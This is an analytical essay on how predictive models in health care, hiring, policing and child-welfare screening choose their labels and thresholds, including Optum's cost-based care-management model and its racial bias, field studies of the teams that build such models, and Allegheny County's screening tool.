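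The ONC brief suggests that a hospital's size matters less than whether it belongs to a larger system. In 2024, 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds reported testing for accuracy, compared with 74% of those with more than 400. Among independent hospitals the figure was 41%, against 76% among system members. That gap had widened in a year, as the figure rose ten points for system members and fell from 44% for independent hospitals. A small hospital in a large system can rely on the system's analysts, while an independent one may have only the vendor to ask.

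These figures probably overstate how much checking goes on. Only about half of hospitals replied to the survey, and the results are self-reported. The questions also covered whether hospitals had evaluated their models, not whether they had changed a threshold as a result. A hospital could truthfully answer yes if it had measured the sensitivity of Epic's model at the recommended threshold and changed nothing.

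In the ONC brief, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating predictive models, and 25% of all hospitals named four. The most common answers were a special committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Having several groups check a model may be sensible, and the brief compares it to the layers of control in banks, but each group can end up assuming that another has checked the threshold. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The increase may partly reflect how people read the question, but a hospital that doesn't know who built its model will struggle to find out what label it was trained on.

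## A care-management model that predicted cost instead of illness

Epic's billing-code label was only one of several doubtful choices in its first sepsis model, so it's hard to say how much damage the label did by itself. The effect of a label is much easier to measure in another hospital model. US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with several chronic illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive and scarce, so health systems use commercial models to decide who is offered one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these models at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the model's inputs and scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records,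 which outsiders rarely get together.

Their paper doesn't name the manufacturer. Evans and Mathews (2019), in *Researchers Find Racial Bias in Hospital Algorithm*, identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and reported that more than 50 organisations used the model.

The health system automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th, it sent information about them to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. It did neither for patients below the 55th percentile.

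### Why leaving race out didn't help

Optum's model was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in a given year from the previous year's insurance claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race as a feature. The health system used the predicted spending as a measure of need.

Spending depends on how ill people are and how much care they get. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport to the clinic, time off work or a reason to trust the doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses and found that Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients' costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits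 and dialysis.

A model trained on these records learns the pattern correctly. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one patient's care costs $12,000 a year and the other's costs $10,200. A model that predicts cost accurately gives the second patient a lower score. It can do this without data on race, because the two patients' past costs and procedures already differ. If the cut-off falls between their scores, the programme selects only the first patient, though both are equally ill.

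At the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

Two obvious checks would have missed this: comparing the scores with what patients went on to cost, and counting how many Black patients the programme selected. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the model understated Black patients' costs only slightly, if at all, relative to white patients'. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the higher cut-off. That share would seem generous if both groups were equally sick, but Black patients had 1.9 chronic illnesses on average, against 1.2 for white patients.

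### How much the label mattered

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping patients at the 97th-percentile cut-off. They replaced healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped was equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% came from the swaps, although Evans and Mathews attributed it to an alternative algorithm. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, and they went in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there. The figure shows how large the disparity was by one measure, but a better model wouldn't necessarily produce the same share.

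A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and what share of those patients were Black.

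| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Any of the three labels would have been easy to defend. Obermeyer and colleagues call total cost a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money.

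But the table shows that even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a good reason to choose a different label. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home, so the relevant costs are the avoidable ones. The total-cost model found fewer of these than the avoidable-cost model did, and barely more than the model that predicted illness.

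### What the doctors changed

Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile, so they could in principle have corrected the scores. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To see how much human judgement had contributed, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling the same proportion of patients at each score level but choosing them at random, which gave a Black share of 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level raised the share to 26.9%.

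So the actual process achieved 0.9 of a possible 8.6 percentage points, about a tenth of the available correction. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the doctors' effect, because the difference from random selection had a p-value of 0.83 and could easily be chance. The enrolled patients also weren't noticeably sicker than a random selection. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection and 6.4% under selection by predicted health.

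The doctors don't deserve all the blame for this. Enrolment also depended on which clinic patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data don't record, such as knowing who would accept help. A doctor can notice that one patient is sicker than the score suggests, but would need thousands of records to see that Black patients are generally sicker than white patients with the same score. The doctors had formal authority over whom to recommend, but the choice to predict cost had already largely determined how patients were sorted.

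### Who answered for the choice

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The researchers worked unpaid and hoped the company would include the improvements in a future version. The reduction was measured in a test, so it doesn't show that any hospital received a corrected model.

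In public, the company was more defensive. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes UnitedHealth as welcoming the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The company added that the score was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The model did predict cost well, but nobody had disputed that. Pointing to the doctor's expertise shifts responsibility to doctors, whose decisions had barely changed the programme's racial make-up.

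In an interview with Fierce Healthcare, the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how one medical centre had used it. She said good practice was to combine several kinds of information. Her question is fair because, although Optum chose the label, the health system decided to rank patients' needs by their predicted spending and seems to have set the two cut-offs itself.

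Vendors had encouraged that use, though. In *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*, Ross (2020) found that the makers of the most widely used products advertised them as a way to direct resources to the neediest patients, and that none warned customers about racial disparities. At least half a dozen other common products predicted cost in a similar way. In one case Ross examined, a white patient's score was four times that of a Black patient with very similar health problems.

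The cost label was also an industry standard. Obermeyer and colleagues note that in 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse, just as the illness model in the table captured less of the total cost. Optum chose the label for its own product, but the profession's way of evaluating such products made predicting illness look like a mistake.

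*New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive the day after the study came out. They cited state law that bars insurers from using discriminatory algorithms, and told the company to prove that the model was not biased or stop using it. They considered the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Two US senators then wrote to two federal agencies and five large insurers to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

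The New York inquiry does not appear to have led to a published finding or a penalty. In 2024 the state's financial regulator told insurers that they would be responsible for biased results from outside tools. But Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a memo about underwriting and pricing, not the selection of patients for extra care.

The health systems that bought these models said less. Partners HealthCare in Boston, now Mass General Brigham, had used Optum's model. Its spokesman told Evans and Mathews that Partners was vigilant about how its algorithms performed and that one of its researchers had co-written the study. That researcher, Christine Vogeli, told Ross that nobody explains to buyers that the software is less likely to pick out Black patients because they have historically used health care differently. Partners could discover this itself because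 it had researchers and linked medical records, which many customers lack.

### Audits since the study

*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that health systems still often use cost data to identify high-risk patients. A model that predicts spending more accurately also reproduces gaps in spending more accurately, so better technology won't fix this. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026), a new cost model put 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, while an existing Medicare formula put 10.1% there. By actual costs, the figure was 16.0%. These models adjust payments and don't choose patients for extra care, but a hospital that used the new one to rank need would probably put more Black patients at the bottom of the list.

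Payment formulas can be corrected for this directly. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) tested two methods on data from 4.4 million beneficiaries. Both met fairer spending targets for minority groups without making the formula fit worse overall, though someone still has to decide what the fair target is.

When UC Davis Health in California built its own care-management model, it chose to predict whether a patient would have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months, instead of predicting cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of equity, technology and population health specialists met over two years to guide the model's development and check it for bias. They tested it on 114,311 patients. The scores overstated everyone's risk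 because the developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital visit. But they overstated it less for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients, so a white patient was less likely to have a hospital visit than a Black or Hispanic patient with the same score.

At the cut-off of 60, the model flagged 51% of the Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, 39% of the white patients and 35% of the Hispanic patients. By this measure, sensitivity, it worked best for Black patients. But 34% of the Black patients it flagged later had such a stay, compared with 20% of the white patients it flagged. This suggests that white patients were getting attention at a lower level of risk. Part of the difference arises because Black patients were twice as likely to have a hospital stay, so neither measure shows whether the cut-off was fair.

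Even this unusually careful team had limited control over the main choices. Gupta and colleagues write that the outcome was "predetermined" by the health system's need to reduce hospital and emergency visits. The cut-off reflected how many patients the outreach staff could handle, and managers kept it after the audit, partly because they thought it reduced bias for some groups. However, the team improved data collection, trained staff and had them call patients at different times of the month. Care managers and doctors still decided which flagged patients to contact.

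A more basic limit is that the audit tested the model only against the outcome it was built to predict, hospital and emergency visits. Optum's model passed the equivalent test because its scores matched costs for both races. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of illness. Hospital visits are probably a better guide to need than total spending, but a sick patient who avoids hospitals still counts as not needing help.

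*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study from Mount Sinai in New York, presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels by race and risk category. Using 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available, the researchers could tell which of total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions would produce the least bias. A hospital could run this check before buying or building a model, while the label is still easy to change.

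Correcting the label is also different from adjusting a model's results to equalise them across groups. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a 2025 review of seven disputed health algorithms by Coots, Linn and colleagues, argues that popular fairness adjustments can make outcomes worse for patients of every race. It treats a biased label as a separate problem and recommends judging a design by its consequences for patients. For a care-management programme, that would mean asking who benefits from a place, which is harder to measure than illness or cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems usually avoid the question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

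## Field studies of the teams that build the models

Most of the hospital evidence comes from records of scores and diagnoses, and from what happens when researchers swap one label for another. Records rarely show how people chose the label or the cut-off. To find out, a few researchers have used ethnography, spending months or years watching the people involved work and asking them about it. They studied a car-finance business, a multinational's recruitment department, a Dutch police station and a hospital in North Carolina.

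### From "quality" to a credit score of 500

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at DataVector, their pseudonym for a US e-commerce and media company. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these details to car dealers as leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

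Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different lending rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared because they had little reason to.

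CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and people with higher scores were more likely to get a loan. The team therefore tried to predict everyone else's scores. The scores it had were only ranges, such as 476 to 525, and different suppliers used different ranges. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a single cut-off at 500 because, according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan. Most of the ranges then no longer needed reconciling, and the label became whether a person's score was above 500.

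The cut-off therefore came from the business side, and it suited the data scientist partly because it made the data easier to clean. Passi and Barocas don't report anyone weighing missed good borrowers against bad ones sent to dealers. Under the matching plan, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but under the new plan people with scores below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to similar people before.

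Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the matching plan was fairer. A model trained on dealers' past decisions would repeat any prejudice in them, while a credit-score cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they used to ignore. The team didn't explicitly debate either point, and its choices depended much more on which data it had and what other data would cost.

The model never worked because too many people fell in the 476 to 525 range, where it did little better than chance. The team considered buying more data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying it first. The company halted the project two months later, so its effects on borrowers remain hypothetical. A business analyst who had been there when the team chose the stand-in explained the failure in terms of how hard it was to separate people just above 500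 from people just below. By then the stand-in had largely replaced the original aim, even for him.

### The recruiters who moved the threshold

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021), the best-known hiring study, followed developers at a large international organisation for two years. The developers wanted to get human experts "out the loop" and use data to identify who would make a good employee. They alternated between excluding and including the recruiters' expertise, and ended up combining it with machine learning. The researchers attribute this to mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made both developers and recruiters think about how they knew what they claimed to know.

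*Hiring Algorithms* (2019), an earlier paper apparently about the same company, gives more detail on who made which choice. The same three researchers spent 726 hours over seven months observing graduate recruitment at a consumer goods company they call MultiCo, and conducted 50 formal and informal interviews. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 trainee positions. The human resources (HR) team had run the process with standard online tests, followed by assessments by managers. HR, which some managers jokingly called the bias police, hid CVs from the managers and challenged them when they rejected someone for poor "cultural fit".

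In 2018 MultiCo replaced the tests with an outside vendor's computer games, which measured traits such as assertiveness. An in-house AI team built a model that compared each applicant's results with those of the company's top performers and gave a match percentage. The same team calculated a fixed threshold from a pilot, and HR agreed to reject applicants who scored below it. HR staff rejected these applicants manually because the HR team thought a fair process needed a human in the loop.

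Human judgement shaped the model before any recruiter saw a score. The data scientists could keep recruiters out of the calculation, but they still needed somebody at MultiCo to judge who was good at the job. The pilot's top performers were 40 employees with high appraisal scores, and appraisals are usually managers' opinions. All 40 had been hired without the new games, so the model could learn nothing about people whom earlier selection had wrongly rejected.

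Recruiters changed the fixed threshold that the data scientists had set. In Germany, where the trainee programme was popular, HR could demand a match of at least 85%. A less popular programme in Britain would have missed its hiring targets at that level, so recruiters lowered the threshold. They also let through individuals who had missed it by a point. The HR manager worried that these exceptions made the process inconsistent and asked the AI team for separate thresholds for different situations, each fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. The recruiters and data scientists then began to negotiate a replacement for the original threshold.

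Managers had less discretion, since most applicants below the threshold never reached them. One sales manager wanted to hire his own intern, who had already done well in the job but had failed the games. The manager was furious, and HR defended the result on grounds of consistency. Managers could still turn down applicants who passed, and some began looking for qualities that the games didn't measure because they feared repeatedly hiring the same kind of person.

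Several months after the launch, the AI team discovered that one group of applicants had skipped the filter. The manager in charge of the analysis was unhappy because this spoiled her planned comparison of candidates before and after the algorithm. But the mistake gave MultiCo a rare look at people whom the model would normally have removed, and one of them received a job offer. Meanwhile, human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager questioned the algorithm, while the AI team's manager questioned the human assessors. To check either one, they would have needed data on how both accepted and rejected applicants performed in the job. Van den Broek and colleagues, who call their findings preliminary, report no such data.

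### The intelligence officers who replaced the predictions

The departures from the threshold at MultiCo were eventually discovered, but managers at a Dutch police station did not notice a much larger change that affected them.

For *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) studied the station's intelligence department for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, observing for 565 hours and conducting 33 interviews. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva published the research in *Organization Science* as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. The research is about the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft are likely in the coming week.

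The Dutch police built CAS themselves, partly to control which data went into it. Their data scientists divided the country into small squares and trained the model to predict whether a given crime would happen in each square within two weeks. They chose 47 predictive variables, left out data about individuals to prevent profiling, and set the thresholds that determined whether a square appeared on the map and in what colour. Police managers decided where to send officers. Intelligence officers, back-office staff who had mainly searched databases for colleagues, were given the new job of passing the data scientists' predictions on to the managers with some explanation.

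At first the intelligence officers copied out everything. This took 168 menu selections for each weekly overview and produced a long list that the managers found too unfocused to use. The officers then tried to find out why particular squares turned red. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons, and one officer said that even the top three variables for each prediction would help. The data scientists replied that the mathematics was too complex and gave them a general list of variables.

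Waardenburg treats this opacity as built into machine learning, but that seems too generous to the data scientists. CAS, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model, used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. The data scientists could in principle have listed the variables that contributed most to each square's score. From such a list, the intelligence officers could have seen whether a prediction came from recent burglaries or from the kind of people who lived nearby, though not what caused the crimes. One officer said the first case called for extra patrols and the second for advice to residents about locks.

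The data scientists also resisted corrections. The intelligence officers worked out that CAS probably timed a burglary by the start of the period when the residents were out, so a burglary sometime between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. counted as a morning one. They suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one. When an intelligence officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area.

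The intelligence officers had more success with the police managers, who wanted shorter and more concrete advice. The officers cut the average list from 28 time periods to five and from 56 locations to two, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them. The designers had kept data about individuals out of the model, but the officers added names of possible suspects to the predictions because managers told them this would make the predictions more useful.

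Eventually they stopped relying on CAS. They had a local IT desk build a spreadsheet tool that summarised past crimes in a way they could check, formed their own view of the problem, and sometimes compared it with the output of CAS. They presented the managers with a single slide of advice that gave no source. Their department head thought the managers shouldn't be bothered with which tools they had used. The managers often looked at their phones during the presentations and then usually followed the advice. The managers kept the formal authority to deploy officers, but much of the real authority now belonged to their advisers, whose job had once been to look up information.

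While the intelligence officers were editing the predictions, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year and the station won a national award. The managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that burglary may have fallen for other reasons, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. Even if better policing did cause the drop, nobody could tell how much CAS contributed, because the managers saw only two of every 56 predicted locations, along with other people's additions.

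### Doctors set the alert, and nurses make it work

Duke University Hospital built its own sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, and gave its future users a say from the beginning. Frontline clinicians proposed the project in 2015. They had already worked with an alert that failed. It appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff dismissed it 86% of the time.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describe the work. Most of the writers helped build the system, so they had reason to see it as a success. But the first paper also draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist during a two-and-a-half-year project.

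At Duke, clinicians from several specialties chose the criteria for the sepsis that the model would learn to predict, including the time windows and cut-offs for each measurement. Their choice was partly constrained because they aligned the criteria with Medicare's measure of sepsis treatment, on which the hospital had been doing badly. They also reviewed all the data that went into the model. The team deliberately included antibiotics and blood tests that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, because these inputs improved the model's performance. Critics objected to the same kind of input in Epic's model. Involving clinicians doesn't necessarily lead to a different choice of inputs, but the people making this one understood that an order for antibiotics can mean a doctor already suspects sepsis.

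Clinicians and developers chose the threshold by reviewing patients' charts over several rounds. They settled on a risk score of 60%, at which about one flagged patient in five had sepsis. If the scores were calibrated, at least three in five would have had it, so this threshold, like those for Epic's second version, couldn't have come from the simple cost formula. But the clinicians had seen what kinds of patients it would flag, which a hospital that accepts a vendor's recommended number may never do. Hospital leaders had asked for a high share of correct alerts, and agreed to a model whose scores couldn't be explained if that made it more accurate.

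Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. To spare the doctors, the team sent the alerts to rapid response nurses who worked throughout the hospital. A nurse had to phone the emergency doctor about every high-risk patient, and only the doctor could decide to treat the patient for sepsis. A committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff met monthly to discuss complaints and change procedures.

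The phone calls were delicate, because a nurse was telling a doctor in another department to reconsider a patient whom the nurse often hadn't met. Some doctors wanted to know why the software had flagged the patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the Duke nurse Dina Sarro told *WIRED* for *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. So the nurses began reading the patient's chart before calling to present a full clinical picture, which the designers hadn't planned for. Over time, the nurses became skilled at assessing sepsis remotely.

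Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this repair work. In their account, the new system disrupted relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses did most of the work of repairing them, including working out how to give a doctor unwelcome information tactfully. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue such work, while people who build the model get recognition. A design decision also gave the nurses more work. The leaders had given up explanations for the sake of accuracy, but doctors still wanted reasons, so the nurses had to find them in the chart.

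Duke became a supplier itself when it licensed the model to the company Cohere Med in 2019. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) describes a later test on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. A hospital that adopts the model takes on the label and inputs that Duke's clinicians chose. It also takes on Duke's threshold unless it repeats the chart reviews.

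### Why authority ended up in different places

| Site | Who decided before | What the designers planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCorp | Dealers judged the leads they bought | A cut-off of 500 would screen people first | The company halted the project |
| MultiCo | HR and managers | HR would apply the AI team's fixed threshold | Recruiters varied it, then sought new ones from the AI team |
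| Dutch police | Police managers | Intelligence officers would explain CAS to managers | Intelligence officers substituted their own advice |
| Duke | Emergency doctors | Nurses would relay alerts and doctors would decide | Doctors still decided, after nurses had prepared the case |

CarCorp's threshold came from business analysts, but in-house data scientists set or helped set the threshold at the other three sites. What happened to it afterwards seems to have depended a great deal on how much contact the data scientists had with the model's users, and people who couldn't get the model changed worked around it. Duke's developers met clinicians regularly and could change the system when the clinicians complained. MultiCo's AI and HR teams argued face to face. The Dutch data scientists worked in a different building from the intelligence officers, met them about twice a year and rarely spoke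 to police managers.

The police workaround may well have produced better advice, but it made the decisions harder to trace. An auditor checking whether predictions were sending too many patrols to poor neighbourhoods would naturally have examined CAS, its variables and its thresholds. By the end, that would have revealed little about where this station sent its patrols or why, because the spreadsheet and the intelligence officers' own judgement mattered more, which the managers who acted on the advice didn't know.

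Developers can't simply arrange contact, as another field study shows. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024) followed AI developers at a multinational fashion company for four years. The developers needed to learn from store managers, finance managers and the people who allocated stock, but had no power to make them cooperate. The same developers succeeded in one project and failed in another. They did better when it was clear whose job the task was, the task was central to that job, and everyone did it in much the same way. Sepsis care in an emergency department plausibly meets the first two conditions. Explaining crime predictions was a new task for the Dutch intelligence officers, who said they sometimes didn't know where their work ended.

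Bringing experts back in also has a drawback. *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (2025) builds on the MultiCo researchers' idea of mutual learning and notes that algorithms then come to replicate what people already consider valuable. A company that adopts AI because it distrusts its managers' judgement may therefore end up with a model that reproduces some of that judgement.

These findings come from a few organisations that agreed to let researchers in, and those are probably more open to criticism than most. The police study followed one station in a national force, and the Duke hospital had money, data scientists and doctors who wanted the project. This negotiation might not happen at all at an employer that buys a finished product and has no AI team to negotiate with.

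The studies also measured little of what happened to the people affected by the models. They don't establish whether MultiCo hired better trainees or whether the intelligence officers' advice prevented more burglaries than CAS would have. The Duke papers describe a registered clinical trial but not its results. Larger reviews can't yet provide the missing evidence. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, published in January 2026, found that studies of models in clinical use differed too much in design, setting and outcomes for their results to be pooled.

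## Room to overrule: child-protection screeners and insurance care coordinators

The Dutch intelligence officers could replace their software's predictions because no manager checked whether they followed them. Many other organisations have rules about when staff may depart from a model's output. A county in Pennsylvania gives hotline staff a score for children who may be in danger. A company owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, gives its care coordinators an estimate of how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. Each organisation describes its model as an aid to the people who decide. Researchers have measured how often the county's staff overruled the score. It is disputed whether the insurer's staff had the same freedom, and a lawsuit about the model has not yet gone to trial.

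### Allegheny County's score

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county will investigate. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse, and the screeners have discretion over the rest. Since August 2016, they have also seen a score from a predictive model. According to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology won the contract to develop the model.

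*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version of the tool worked. One model estimated the probability that the county would remove a child from home, and another the probability of a further call about the child. Both used county records about everyone connected with the call, including past welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score from either model for any child on the call.

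If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate by default. Despite the name, a screener could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agreed.

### What staff did with wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a software fault sometimes made database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with the county could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Showing staff false scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault gave the researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice when a model is wrong.

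The analysis covers 11,802 calls on which screeners had a real choice. Screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's introduction, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for, but the tool clearly influenced which families they chose. Among calls that met the mandatory criterion when correctly scored, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

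But screeners and supervisors sometimes overruled the screen. They decided against investigating 34% of the calls that it labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake.

Screeners did even better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the rest. Families who should have been flagged as mandatory were about as likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

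Screeners seem to have been better at noticing when a score understated the danger than when it overstated it. Outside the highest band, they didn't clearly treat families with inflated scores differently from other families with the same displayed score, and more than half of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. Some of those investigations may have been needed, since a family whose correct score was 17 would still be among the riskier ones. Screeners' greater attention to missed danger is understandable in a job where the worst mistake is to leave a child in danger, though an unnecessary investigation also harms a family.

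A "wrong" score in this study differs from what the model would have calculated with correct inputs. The study doesn't test whether screeners can tell when a correctly calculated score is inaccurate for a particular child, which is probably harder. Most of the errors were also small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons the screeners could catch so many errors. They had the details of the call, they could open the same county records the model used, where the correct information still appeared, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired after the tool was introduced have never worked without a score, and the study can't show whether they would do as well.

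### Discretion and race

Staff discretion could narrow or widen racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of Black children whose cases the county investigated fell slightly after the tool arrived, while the share of white children rose slightly. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the scores mechanically. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with the screeners' decisions and would have been 20% without them.

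The county later told the researchers that its records contained duplicate identities. It sent them scores corrected for the software fault and a better way to identify children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeats the calculations with the new data, and the main result holds.

The county never proposed to follow the scores mechanically, so the 20% figure is for a hypothetical policy. A smaller gap also doesn't show that screeners picked the right children. Discretion can also widen disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendants were Black, and the racial gap in detention grew.

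### What screeners could not overrule

A screener who overrides one family's score does not change how the score is designed. Gerchick and colleagues audited that design for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). They had the county's data and the weights of several versions of the model, and they argue that its developers made policy decisions while treating them as technical ones.

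The versions they examined were trained to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The county carries out removals, and the tool influences which families the county investigates, so its predictions can help cause the removals that later make them count as correct. The county's web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is closer to what a screener wants to know, but the audited versions did not predict it.

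The features used to score families included jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. Families who rely on public services are likely to leave more of these records than families who can pay for private help. Parents can't change their past, so an old record can keep raising a family's score. The developers used a statistical cut-off they called "rather arbitrary" to decide which features to keep. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this cut-off could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis or past use of benefits affected the chance of an investigation.

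The scores are also easy to misread. A 20, the highest score, means that a child's estimated probability of removal is in the top 5% of a set of cases from 2010 to 2014, not that removal is certain. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later removed.

Showing only the highest score in the family has a larger effect. Gerchick and colleagues imagine three children who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the child who scored 5, but the tool treats the whole family as high risk because of the 18. In the testing data, 15% of children scored from 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of having at least one child in that range. Siblings share many records, so the real increase is smaller, but larger families still have more chances to be flagged.

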